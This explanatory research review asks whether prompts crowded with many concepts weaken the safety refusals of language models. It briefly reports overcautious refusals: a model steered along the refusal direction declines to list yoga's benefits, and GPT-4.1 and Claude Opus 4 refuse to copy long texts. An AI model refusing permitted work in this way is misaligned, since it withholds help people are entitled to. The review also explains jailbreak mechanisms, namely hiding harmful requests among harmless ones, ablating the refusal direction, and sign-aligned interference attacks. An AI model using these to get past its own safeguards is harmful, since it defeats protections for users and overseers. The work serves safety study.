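# Overloading language models with many concepts at once: does it weaken their safety behaviour?

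## The question and the background it needs

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one piece at a time. Companies that release such models as assistants train them to decline harmful requests, and the training usually works when a harmful request appears alone. It works less well when the same request appears among unrelated questions or at the end of a very long text. *Safety in Batches?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest case, in which a model reliably refuses a harmful question asked alone but answers the same question, stated just as explicitly, when the prompt also includes a few harmless ones.

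The overload hypothesis is one explanation for why the other concepts in a prompt might affect whether a model refuses a request. According to this hypothesis, a model can handle only so many concepts at once, and a crowded prompt degrades the internal signal on which refusal depends. Other explanations do not require such a limit.

The load of a prompt is how much a model must handle at once. One kind of load is the number of separate items, such as questions, and another is the number of instructions that apply to a single answer. A third is the number of bindings, which are links between an entity and its value (Ann has the key, Ben has the map) that the model must keep apart. A fourth is the length of the prompt. Raising one kind of load often raises another. Twenty questions take up more text than one, for example, so experiments on crowded prompts have to separate the effect of the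 number of items from the effect of length. These experiments often use batch prompts, which contain several separate questions for the model to answer together, and many-shot prompts, which contain many example dialogues that the model may imitate.

### From tokens to concepts

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and its context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. At each token position, the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises it at each layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) treat this vector, the residual stream, as a communication channel in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Every layer reads from the stream and adds a result to it, which stays there unless a later layer deletes it.

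Attention moves information from one position to another. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. Each head computes a "value" vector at every position. At the current position, it takes a weighted average of the value vectors for the current and earlier tokens, transforms that average, and adds the result to the residual stream. The weights are positive and sum to one, so increasing one token's weight reduces the total left for the others.

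The model produces the first word of its answer from the vector at the last position of the prompt. Earlier sentences can affect that word only through attention, which moves information into this vector. The vector has a fixed size, ranging from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage and colleagues expected this space to be in high demand. They calculated that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the vector has dimensions, and the later layers that read from it contain about the same number. They also saw hints that some neurons and attention heads free up space by erasing what other layers wrote.

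Many researchers suppose that a model represents a concept, or feature, as a direction in this space. On this view, the more strongly a concept is present, the further the activation (the vector that a particular prompt produces) extends along that direction. A model could store more features than the space has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. The overlap causes interference, which is the error that other active features introduce when reading any one feature. To find out whether activations contain some piece of information, researchers often train a simple classifier, called a probe, on them.

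### How models learn to refuse

After a model has learned language from a very large body of text, its developers train it further to be a helpful and harmless assistant. They can fine-tune it on demonstrations, which are examples of good answers, including refusals. They can also train it on preferences, rewarding it for the better of several possible answers. For this they often use a reward model, which takes a request and an answer and returns a single score for qualities such as helpfulness and safety.

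A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer out of a model despite this training. *Jailbroken* (Wei et al., 2023) proposed two ways safety training can leave room for jailbreaks. The first is a conflict of objectives. Developers also train models to follow instructions, and a prompt can be written so that refusing means disobeying. The second is mismatched generalization. Models acquire their general abilities from vast and varied data, while safety training uses far less data and, according to *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), tends to overfit to the patterns in it. A model may therefore be able to process a kind of prompt without having learned to refuse harmful requests in that form.

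Some systems add a guard model, a separate model that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. Researchers also use guard models to score experiments, which affects nearly every reported result in this field.

### Counting failures

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. The judge of which answers are harmful is normally a guard model or similar classifier, or a general chat model instructed to grade them, and seldom a person.

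Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work out what an imperfect judge does to the figure. Let α be the true rate of harmful answers. The expected measured rate is then

(share of harmful answers the judge catches) × α + (share of harmless answers it wrongly flags) × (1 − α).

In their example, two systems both give harmful answers half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. On the first system the judge misses harmful answers more often than it flags harmless ones, and on the second it does the reverse, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%. The measured rate also depends on the number of tries. A request with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so a study that counts a request as successful if any try works will report a far higher rate than one that samples a single answer.

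Real judges vary widely in how many harmful answers they catch. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) ran four judges on the same 596 human-labelled answers. A dedicated classifier caught 97% of the harmful answers, while three small chat models caught 65%, 17% and 6%. Gao then put friendly, irrelevant sentences before and after the harmful text. This reversed 0.4% of the classifier's correct "harmful" verdicts and between 18% and 69% of the chat models', though two of the chat models had few such verdicts to reverse (47 and 16). Crowded prompts also produce replies with a harmful passage between harmless ones, so a chat-model judge that reads the whole reply may undercount the failures.

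Judges also err in the other direction, by counting harmless answers as successful attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn and colleagues, 2026) compared four judges with 6,642 human labels on answers to jailbreak attempts and found that the judges made many such errors and were on average only slightly better than chance. The sample was hard to judge because it included only answers that another automated judge had already flagged, which left out the obvious refusals. Combining judges did not solve the problem, because they tended to make the same mistakes. That is some reason for caution about Kim and colleagues' figures too, which come from a majority vote of three guard models. Newer judges can also disagree with each other, as in *MultiBreak* (2026), where two recent judges gave attack success rates that differed by about 30% for each of two models.

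A rise within one study, where the judge and the number of tries stay fixed, is therefore better evidence than a difference between studies. Even then, the judge may be less accurate on long replies that mix several topics than on short replies about one.

### The refusal direction

Success rates describe behaviour. To look for a cause inside the model, most researchers use the refusal direction. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found this direction in 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Safety training relied on fine-tuning for some of these models and used preferences for others.

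The method is short. The team ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the formatting tokens that follow the user's text, just before the answer begins. For each layer and each of these positions they took the difference of the averages:

r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions).

This gave many candidate directions per model. They tested each one on separate instructions to see how well it switched refusal off and on and how little it changed anything else, then kept the best.

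Removing the direction means deleting each activation's component along r, at every layer and every token. An activation x becomes x − (r̂·x)r̂, where r̂ is r scaled to length one. After this change, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction means adding r to the activations at a single layer, which made models refuse harmless requests. One Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous.

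When Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction, competence, meaning how well a model performs the task itself, barely changed. The largest Llama-3 model scored 79.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 79.9% before the removal, and 90.8% on school mathematics, compared with 91.2%. Refusal can therefore fail while the rest of the model works normally. This result doesn't show whether a crowded prompt makes refusal fail in that way.

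Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, repeated the experiment on Qwen3-14B, a 40-layer open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They took the direction at layer 25, four tokens from the end of the sequence, where removing it reduced refusal most. Removing it raised compliance with harmful requests from 11% to 91%, and adding it cut compliance with harmless requests from 94% to 1%. They then used the same direction to track how refusal weakened during long reasoning.

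A later test on the same model gave a different result. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) took their direction from layer 33. Removing it raised refusal of harmful requests from 78% to 94%, and adding it made the model refuse only 33% of harmless requests. The most likely reason is that they chose the layer where the averages for harmful and harmless prompts were furthest apart, whereas Zhao and colleagues chose theirs by its effect on refusal. The layer 33 direction also failed a check from the original method, which rejects any direction whose removal changes the model's output on harmless prompts too much. It scored 1.59, and the limit is 0.1. The two teams also used different requests, so the choice of layer may not explain the whole difference. Still, a direction can separate harmful from harmless prompts very clearly without controlling refusal, so a study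 that tracks "the refusal direction" under load should first show that its direction controls refusal.

A single direction also does not account for all refusals. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), removing the direction cut the refusal rate on harmful requests to zero in an OLMo model and a Qwen model, but only from 90% to 47.5% in a Llama model. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, such as declining on safety grounds and declining for lack of ability, although pushing a model along any of them had much the same effect. *Minionese* (2026) summarises two more results from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (a different Zhao group from the Qwen3-14B team) extracted a harmfulness direction from the tokens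 of the user's instruction and a separate refusal direction from the tokens after it. A model could therefore represent a request as harmful and still not refuse it.

That possibility limits what researchers can infer from the refusal signal, which is how strongly an activation points along the refusal direction. A weak signal in a crowded prompt could equally mean that the model has not detected the harm or that it has detected it and is about to answer anyway. Arditi and colleagues also left open what their direction represents, which might be "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

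### The overload hypothesis and its rivals

The overload hypothesis is really four premises, and each can fail separately.

1. Concepts that a model handles together share a limited capacity. The fixed size of the residual stream makes this plausible. But a model has one such vector for every token, so a longer prompt also brings more room, and any shortage would have to arise where attention gathers many things into one position.
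2. Crowding corrupts or weakens the signal that a request is harmful. A model might run short of capacity and lose something else, such as the details of its eighth answer.
3. Refusal fails before competence does. A model too overloaded to do the task would produce a useless answer, which is a fault but hardly a dangerous one.
4. Ordinary-looking text is enough to cause this. If the effect needs strange symbols or a carefully built scenario, the special material may be doing the work, and the amount of text may have little to do with it.

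Four rival explanations could account for many of the same results without a capacity limit. More than one can be true, and it matters in practice which are, because each suggests a different fix. For example, training on crowded prompts would fix a gap in the training but might do little about a hard limit on capacity.

- **Diluted attention:** attention has a fixed total to give out, so harmless additions shrink the share that goes to the harmful content even if every representation stays intact.
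- **Learning from examples:** a prompt full of dialogues in which an assistant complies leads the model to continue the pattern.
- **Disguised intent:** the surrounding task or story hides the purpose of the request, and the model does not identify it as harmful.
- **Gaps in safety training:** the model learned to refuse from single, short requests, and the habit does not carry over to prompts of another shape.

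## How many things a model can handle at once

Researchers can test the first premise of the overload hypothesis, that concepts share a limited capacity, without using harmful requests. A task such as remembering which value belongs to which name has one right answer that a program can check, so the results don't depend on an error-prone judge. Models get worse at such tasks as more is added to the prompt. It is harder to establish which kind of load causes the decline and whether one shared limit explains it.

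### Separating the kinds of load

"Many concepts" can mean many items, instructions or bindings, or a long prompt. It can also mean variety, the number of different topics or tasks in one prompt. Each kind of load needs its own experimental control.

| Kind of load | What usually rises with it | A control that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Length of the prompt and of the answer | Pad a few items with irrelevant text until the prompt is as long as one with many items |
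| Instructions | Difficulty of the task, because every instruction restricts the same answer | Use instructions that apply to separate parts of the answer |
| Bindings | Length, and the distance between a fact and the question about it | Swap some bindings for filler, keeping the length and the position of the relevant fact the same |
| Variety | The number of separate task descriptions | Compare equal numbers of questions from one task and from many, each with its own description |
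| Length | The amount of text that resembles the answer | Add unrelated text and similar text in separate tests |

*LongIns* (Gavin, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark, used two of these comparisons. It gave models a list of questions with answers, about a tenth of which were wrong, and asked them to identify the wrong ones. Some prompts drew all their questions from one type of task and others mixed several types. The benchmark also compared prompts of equal length that contained different numbers of questions, so length could not explain any difference in accuracy. Accuracy fell quickly in most models as the number of questions rose, though not in GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were among the strongest models tested.

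### Bindings

The most direct test of a shared capacity measures how many bindings a model can keep track of. In *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave models a list of K pairs, each linking a name to a one-word task. In some trials, unrelated filler text followed the list. The models then had to give the task for one randomly chosen name. Guessing among all the possible tasks would succeed 4% of the time.

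They defined capacity as the load at which recall falls halfway from the model's accuracy with a single pair to chance. In 11 open models of up to 3 billion parameters, this midpoint load, K₅₀, roughly followed

K₅₀ = c × N^0.82,

where N is the number of parameters and c is a constant. Doubling a model's size therefore multiplied its capacity by about 1.8. The fit is loose (R² = 0.73), covers only four model families, and came from a search of the data after the fact.

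A coarser sweep of 29 models, some as large as 12 billion parameters, found thresholds from 3 to 24 bindings, and 24 was the most the test could measure. In this sweep, size mattered less than how developers had trained the model. Models from before 2023 had a median threshold of 3, and newer ones had a median of 16. The older Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, had thresholds between 3 and 6. Qwen2.5's threshold rose from 3 at 0.5 billion parameters to 24 at 3 billion, but was only 16 at 7 billion.

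The counts differ from one test to another. OPT-1.3B scored 10 in the sweep and 38 in the finer measurement. Three GPT-2 models scored three bindings each in the sweep, but the finer measurement excluded them because they recalled even a single binding too poorly. Across tests, recall declined gradually as the list grew, with no sharp drop at a particular number, although the fitted curve is smooth by construction and could hide one.

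A falling curve also does not show that a model has run out of room. Ravulapalli and Chadha make the point with a simple formula:

recall = b + (1 − b) × s × a.

Here b is the chance level, s is the probability that the model still holds the value, and a is the probability that it can retrieve the value if it does. A fall in s gives the same curve as an equal fall in a, so a model could hold every binding but have trouble retrieving the right one.

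They also tested for interference by checking whether recall failed more often when the vectors for the names overlapped more. In seven models, a pair's position in the list predicted errors with a score of 0.59 to 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding overlap as a predictor improved the score by less than 0.005. This is only weak evidence against interference, because each vector came from the name, which the model reads before the value, and so could not contain the binding between the two.

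Training can also change the limit. Ravulapalli and Chadha trained a network of 5 million parameters only on this task, and it could learn to handle three or four bindings. Pythia-70M, a general language model 14 times its size, scored 7% with a single binding, barely above chance. The two measurements differ, so they can't be used to calculate how much the training helped, but they suggest that capacity depends on a model's training as well as its size.

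A longer list of pairs is also a longer text, and the binding study did not separate the effects of the two. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) came closer to doing so. It studied proactive interference, psychology's term for older memories disrupting the recall of newer ones. The term describes behaviour and does not imply overlapping directions inside a model. The prompt gave a stream of updates to 46 variables, and the model had to report the latest value of each. The models ranged from 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion parameters and included versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

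Accuracy fell by a roughly constant amount each time the number of updates doubled. When there were few updates, the wrong answers were mostly recent but outdated values of the same variable, but as updates increased, the models increasingly gave values that had never appeared. Telling the models to ignore the earlier values helped very little.

Wang and Sun then kept the length of the stream fixed and changed only how many of the 46 variables the model had to track. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with two variables to under 5% with 46. Input length cannot explain this drop, although the answer did grow longer. Larger models lost less accuracy, while context window size made no measurable difference.

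This is the best evidence for the first premise, because the load rises while the length of the text stays the same. The evidence is weaker for Wang and Sun's further conclusion that every form of load they tested draws on one limited resource. Similar curves can have different causes, and the shape of the curve depended on how the prompt was arranged. When the updates came in strict sequence instead of a random mix, accuracy stayed near perfect up to a threshold and then dropped almost to zero.

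### Instructions

Instructions are harder to count than bindings, because they usually apply to the same piece of text. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) cites earlier work on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. When the only rule was to keep every line of code under 80 characters, the models followed it in 97% and 99% of cases. When five other style rules were added, they followed it in 2% and 20%. The models may have been unable to keep track of all six rules, or the other five may have made short lines harder to write.

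The way researchers count success also affects how large the effect of load appears. In a study by Harada and colleagues that Kutomanov reviews, GPT-4o satisfied 94% of instructions given alone and 85% of those given ten at a time, but only 21% of its answers satisfied all ten. More than half of the drop from 94% to 21% would occur even if load had no effect, because a model with an independent 94% chance of satisfying each instruction would satisfy all ten only 54% of the time.

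Kutomanov's own test uses rules that cannot conflict. The model receives a text of random words and a list of rules, each replacing one word with another, such as every "lake" with "stone". It must rewrite the text, applying all the rules and changing nothing else. The experimenter can set the number of rules, the length of the text and the replacement density, which is the share of words the rules replace.

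Kutomanov estimated from 2,958 requests to GPT-4o mini that the model could handle 37 or 38 rules with 95% of replacements correct. That estimate is for the easiest conditions, at the start of a short text with few words to replace. When every word needed replacing, it fell to 18 or 19 rules. Accuracy also depended on a rule's position in the list. The odds of a correct replacement barely changed over the first eight rules, but for rules 65 to 128 they were about a third of those for the first.

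A follow-up a month later found that most of what had looked like forgotten instructions had other causes. In *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load*, Kutomanov (2026) matched each answer to the original text word by word and showed that the October score had mixed several kinds of failure. A model can lose its place in the text, apply a rule wrongly, or change a word that no rule covers. At most 16% of the October failures were wrong replacements in the right place. In the rest, the model had skipped or repeated passages, or the old scoring had failed to line up the answer with the text.

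The November study measured the three errors separately in seven mostly lightweight models: GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite and three of NVIDIA's Nemotron models. The number of rules at which half the replacements were still correct ranged from 10 for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning to 36 for GPT-4o mini. The October method had put this number at about 45 for GPT-4o mini. Newer models did not do consistently better. The number was 15 for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite and 19 for the older Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, though their margins of error overlap.

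The same increase in load could make one kind of error more common and another less common. Going from very rare replacements to replacing every word raised the odds of losing the place at least 100-fold in all seven models. It also raised the odds of a wrong replacement 69-fold in Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, but lowered them 78-fold in Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Adding rules made two models more likely to lose their place and three less likely, and had no clear effect on the other two. If a single capacity were running out, a heavier load should make all the errors more common. These results fit better with several limits that differ from model to model.

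### Items, length and variety

The closest harmless comparison to the batch prompts in safety experiments is a prompt with many separate items. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4, on eight tasks, such as classifying film reviews or solving sums. The tests used only items that every model had answered correctly when given them one at a time. Each prompt contained between 2 and 2,000 of these items, and the model had to give a combined result, such as the number of positive reviews.

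Success fell slightly at first, dropped noticeably above 200 items, and was below 20% for every model at 2,000. GPT-5 did best, averaging 82% across all tasks and sizes. Shuffling the items made little difference.

These figures may overstate the damage, because a single mistake can make the total wrong. A model that classified 99.9% of reviews correctly would get 1,000 in a row right only 37% of the time. Failed runs also differed widely in how many mistakes they contained. When Chen and colleagues asked the cheaper models to list an answer for each item, failed runs averaged five or six wrong items for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 117 for Grok 4 Fast.

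Models seldom warned the user. They left out some of the items in 171 of 4,620 runs, and they suggested splitting the work into batches in only 27 of those.

To separate the effect of the number of items from that of length, the team added irrelevant sentences to every item, which raised its average length from 136 to 326 tokens. Success at a given number of items barely changed. Overall, success correlated at −0.61 with the number of items and −0.37 with length, but the correlation with length almost disappeared among prompts with the same number of items. The number of items therefore mattered more than length in this test. However, the padding was easy to ignore because it repeated the same few sentences between labels marking it as irrelevant, and the team tried it only on the cheaper models.

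Extra text did more harm in Ravulapalli and Chadha's tests of eight small open models. Adding 256 tokens of unrelated filler between the list and the question cut median recall of eight bindings from 54% to 20%. Longer text also hurt larger models in *Context Rot*, a 2025 report by Hong, Troynikov and Huber from the database company Chroma. They tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several Qwen3 models. Each model had to answer a question using a sentence hidden in a long text. The question and the sentence stayed the same while the surrounding text grew, and performance fell across the models.

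Misleading sentences made this worse. If the question is about the best writing tip from a college classmate, a misleading sentence might give the best tip from a college professor. One such sentence lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the effect grew with the length of the text. Models also did worse when the surrounding text was coherent essays than when its sentences were shuffled, which Hong and colleagues did not expect and could not explain. Chroma's business is helping developers choose what to put into a prompt, so it has an interest in showing that long prompts work badly, but it has published the code for others to check.

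The outdated values in Wang and Sun's test are also distractors of this kind. Both studies suggest that models have the most trouble with material that resembles the information they have to find. This weakens the analogy with safety experiments, where the harmless questions in a prompt may have nothing in common with the harmful one.

Most of this evidence comes from prompts full of similar things (pairs, replacement rules or film reviews), although "many concepts" perhaps most naturally means different ones. *Switch-SWE* (2026), as summarised by Kutomanov, provides one comparison that involves different tasks, in which coding agents had to switch between unfinished programming tasks. Switching lowered the share of tasks they solved by 11.5 percentage points on average. The drop differed between two recent models that were almost equal without switching: GLM-5.3 fell from 49% to 43%, and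 Kimi K3 from 48% to 34.5%.

Most of the models in these studies are older or smaller than the strongest models of late 2026, so counts such as 24 bindings or 36 rules are probably too low for the strongest models. The general decline is better supported because it appears in models of very different sizes and from many developers.

### Why failing to recall is not failing to refuse

A model could lose track of 40 variables and still recognise a dangerous question. The variables' values exist only in the prompt, but the tendency to refuse comes from training, so the prompt only has to supply the harmful request, often in plain words.

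Prohibitions are a closer comparison because they also require a model to hold back, but the results on them conflict. Kutomanov summarises two studies from 2026. In Mittal's, a demanding parallel task lowered compliance with rules about the form of an answer by 2% to 21% but hardly affected compliance with prohibitions. In Gamage's, Mistral Large 3 obeyed 73% of prohibitions at the fifth turn of a conversation and 33% at the sixteenth, while it continued to perform every required action. The results may differ because the load was a parallel task in Mittal's study and a longer conversation in Gamage's.

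A long prompt can make a model refuse a task unnecessarily. When Hong and colleagues asked models to copy long runs of repeated words, GPT-4.1 refused 2.55% of the tasks, usually when the text was about 2,500 words or longer. Claude Opus 4 refused 2.89%, and in some of these refusals it wrote that the request might be a test of whether it would reproduce copyrighted text.

Ravulapalli and Chadha explicitly decline to treat recall as a measure of alignment. One of their own results shows why the two could come apart. The training that turned OLMo-2 from a raw language model into an assistant left its binding threshold at 16 at every stage, although this is the kind of training in which models usually learn to refuse. They also set out the relation between recall and rule-breaking in general. Suppose a model needs certain facts from the prompt to follow a policy. Let r be the probability that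 it recalls them, e₁ the probability that it breaks the policy when it does, and e₀ the probability that it breaks the policy when it does not. Then

probability of a violation = r × e₁ + (1 − r) × e₀.

If e₁ were 2% and e₀ were 10%, a fall in recall from 90% to 50% would raise the violation rate from 2.8% to 6%. If e₁ and e₀ were equal, the same fall would not change the violation rate. If the model tended to decline when it could not recall the facts, worse recall would reduce violations.

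## Interference between concepts stored in the same dimensions

A model needs little memory of the prompt to refuse a plainly worded request, but it must detect that the request is harmful. The second premise of the overload hypothesis is that having many concepts active at once corrupts or weakens the model's internal signal of harm. The most developed argument for this premise comes from research on superposition, which means storing more features in a space than it has dimensions. A model can easily read features stored this way when few are active, but it reads them less accurately as more become active together.

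### Why models pack features together

A space of d dimensions can hold only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d. A model that stores concepts in nearly perpendicular directions can therefore represent many more of them, though they interfere with one another somewhat.

Superposition can be worth the interference because most features are absent from most inputs, so few are active at the same time. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were often active together, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it kept four, arranged in pairs pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent from 90%, it kept all five, spaced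 like the corners of a pentagon.

This condition fails when an input contains many concepts at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, gives an example with three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, the network measures how far the activation points along that feature's direction and treats any negative result as zero. If only one feature is active, the other two give readings of minus one half, which become zero, so the network recovers the input exactly. If all three are equally active, their vectors cancel and the activation is zero. It would also be zero if no feature were active, so no method of reading could tell the two cases apart.

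Complete cancellation is very unlikely in a real model with thousands of dimensions, so the argument for the second premise depends on how large the error becomes as features are added.

### How the error grows

Write each feature as a direction fᵢ of length one, and let aᵢ be how strongly that feature is active. The activation is the sum

h = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …

To read feature t, take the component of h along fₜ:

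reading of t = aₜ + (sum over every other active feature i of aᵢ × (fᵢ·fₜ)).

The first term is the right answer. The other terms are interference, each equal to another feature's strength multiplied by its overlap with t.

Suppose the directions are random. The overlap fᵢ·fₜ is then zero on average, with a variance of 1/d. If k features are active at strength one, the other k − 1 each add an independent error of this kind. The variances add up to (k − 1)/d, so the standard deviation of the total error is about

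√((k − 1)/d).

The table applies this formula to a space of 4,096 dimensions, the width of the residual stream in Llama-3.1-8B. Its values are illustrative, not measurements of any model. A feature counts as present if its reading is above 0.5, so the model misses a feature of strength one when the error is below −0.5.

| Active features | Standard deviation of the error | Present features missed |
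|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | almost none |
| 100 | 0.16 | about 0.07% |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | about 16% |

With 100 active features, a miss requires an error more than three standard deviations from the average. With 1,000, one standard deviation is enough.

The number of stored features does not appear in the formula, because an inactive feature has a strength of zero and adds nothing to the error. A model could store ten million concepts and read each one accurately if few were active at once. However, storing more features creates more opportunities for false alarms. If the model in the example had 32,768 stored features, about 22 absent ones would read as present when 100 others were active, and about 5,000 when 1,000 were active.

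Random interference is as likely to raise a model's internal signal of harm as to lower it. If it were disturbing that signal, crowded prompts should make the model refuse more harmless requests as well as answer more harmful ones, at least if its refusal threshold lies midway between the two cases. Dilution, which only weakens the signal, would make the model answer more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones. Counting unnecessary refusals on crowded prompts would therefore help to distinguish interference from dilution.

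The formula also describes the average case, in which the width has to grow in proportion to k, the number of active features, to keep the error constant. Guaranteeing a small error for every possible combination of k active features requires more width. Shi and colleagues report that reading the features with a single linear map requires a width that grows almost with the square of k. A more elaborate method, which searches for a small set of features that would explain the activation, needs a width only slightly more than proportional to k. In both cases, the required width depends on the number of stored features only through its logarithm. A layer of a language model typically applies a linear map and then a simple nonlinear step, so a single layer cannot run such a search.

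### How trained models differ from the random case

One way a network learns to limit interference is to subtract a fixed amount, called a negative bias, from each reading so that small errors fall below zero. The bias also suppresses weak genuine signals. In the example with 1,000 active features, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 would cut false alarms from 16% to 8% of absent features, but misses would rise from 16% to 27%. The network learns its biases from ordinary inputs, so they suit the amount of interference those inputs cause.

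Spreading the directions more evenly would help very little, and less than changing which features overlap. For 32,768 directions in 4,096 dimensions, random placement gives a typical overlap of 0.0156. A lower bound in the survey by Shi and colleagues implies that no arrangement could bring it below 0.0146.

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, express this as a product. For any two features,

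average interference = overlap × how often both are active × the average product of their strengths when they are.

Two features can overlap heavily without interfering if they never occur together. The product can also be positive, in which case the features reinforce each other. Costa and Tolooshams tested the idea on sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break a model's activations down into features. The most constrained designs reduced overlap mainly among features that were active together. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that, in small networks trained on artificial data, features that often occurred in pairs ended up at right angles.

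This means that a prompt with an unusual mixture of topics might cause interference that ordinary text does not. For example, questions about making a weapon and baking bread rarely appear in the same text, so training puts little pressure on the model to keep their features apart. But related topics tend to have more similar directions, so they could also interfere with each other. The theory therefore does not settle whether adding related or unrelated topics should do more harm.

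Measured overlaps between concept vectors are much larger than those between random directions. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) extracted vectors for 500 concepts from Gemma3-27B, whose residual stream has 5,376 dimensions. The overlaps between pairs averaged 0.032, with a standard deviation of 0.281. Random directions would give a standard deviation of 0.014, about a twentieth as much. In a space of 13 dimensions, random directions would have a standard deviation of 0.281. At face value, this spread would mean an error of 0.84 with ten active concepts.

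That figure is surely too pessimistic. Each vector was the activation for a prompt asking about one concept minus the average activation for 100 ordinary nouns, so it probably mixes many elementary features. The concepts also came mostly from 20 categories, and members of the same category share features.

*Llama Scope* (2024) presents a set of sparse autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B and examines 36 features that respond to wars, pandemics, natural disasters and other threats to humanity. Even the least similar pair had an overlap of 0.28, while the largest overlap between any two of 32,768 random directions in the same space was 0.09. Features related to danger may therefore strengthen one another's readings. If so, a prompt full of alarming subjects could make a model more likely to detect harm.

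The sign of the overlaps can matter more than their size. Suppose a feature that signals harm is active along with 99 others, each of which has an overlap of −0.005 with it. This is a third of the typical random overlap, but because the errors all have the same sign, they add up to about −0.5, and the model misses the feature about half the time, compared with 0.07% of the time when the overlaps were larger but had random signs. The total error grows in proportion to the number of active features when the errors share a sign, but only with the square root of that number when their signs are random.

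### What deliberate attacks show

An attacker can make the errors push in the same direction. Researchers first connected superposition with safety in work on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a network gets them wrong.

Elhage and colleagues attacked their toy networks by changing each input by at most a tenth of the average input's size. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable to these attacks, and their vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. The researchers were reluctant to guess how much of the vulnerability in practical networks comes from superposition, since other theories explain adversarial examples without it.

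In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) describe how an attacker can overwhelm the negative bias that offsets a network's usual interference. The attacker slightly activates many features that overlap with the target, choosing the direction of each change so that every error has the same sign. In the 4,096-dimensional example, 99 features with typical overlaps would produce an error of about 1.5 if their signs matched, compared with 0.16 if their signs were random.

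They tested this in networks that compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, although vulnerability dipped where the features had settled into opposite pairs. Making networks more robust also reduced superposition. Those trained on attacked inputs as well as clean ones stored fewer features per dimension. In the models they compared, the average overlap in ordinary networks was about twice that in robust ones.

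The evidence from a full-sized network is weaker. Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in such a network, so Gorton and Lewis compared versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that differed in robustness. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the robust versions more accurately, which they took as a sign of less superposition. Shi and colleagues object that other differences between the networks could explain this result. They also cite Bereska and colleagues, who estimated the number of features differently and found that it could rise as a network became more robust.

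Stevinson and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment in which networks had to pick the class with the most evidence after compressing the input into fewer dimensions than there were classes. Because the features were known, the team could calculate the best attack from the overlaps between them alone. Attacks found by a standard search had cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 with the calculated ones, where 1 is a perfect match. When the networks had one dimension per class, the features ended up at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

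The team also tried attacks built for one network on another. Only 5% of these attacks worked when the training data let the networks arrange their features differently, compared with 98% when correlations in the data forced all the networks into nearly the same arrangement. The networks had the same number of dimensions in both cases, so this is good evidence that the attacks exploited the arrangement itself.

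The pattern carried over only partly to larger image classifiers. When ten classes were squeezed into two dimensions, the overlaps predicted how an attack would affect the classes it did not target, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, but say they have not shown that it is necessary. Other weaknesses may matter more in networks with plenty of dimensions.

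A busy prompt differs from all of these attacks because the person who adds harmless questions usually hasn't chosen them for their overlap with a harm feature. The errors should therefore have mixed signs and mostly cancel. Stevinson and colleagues similarly argue that interference stays manageable on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once. Attackers get around this by activating features in combinations that natural data never produces. A busy prompt lies between ordinary inputs and these attacks, since its wording is ordinary but its combination of topics may be rare.

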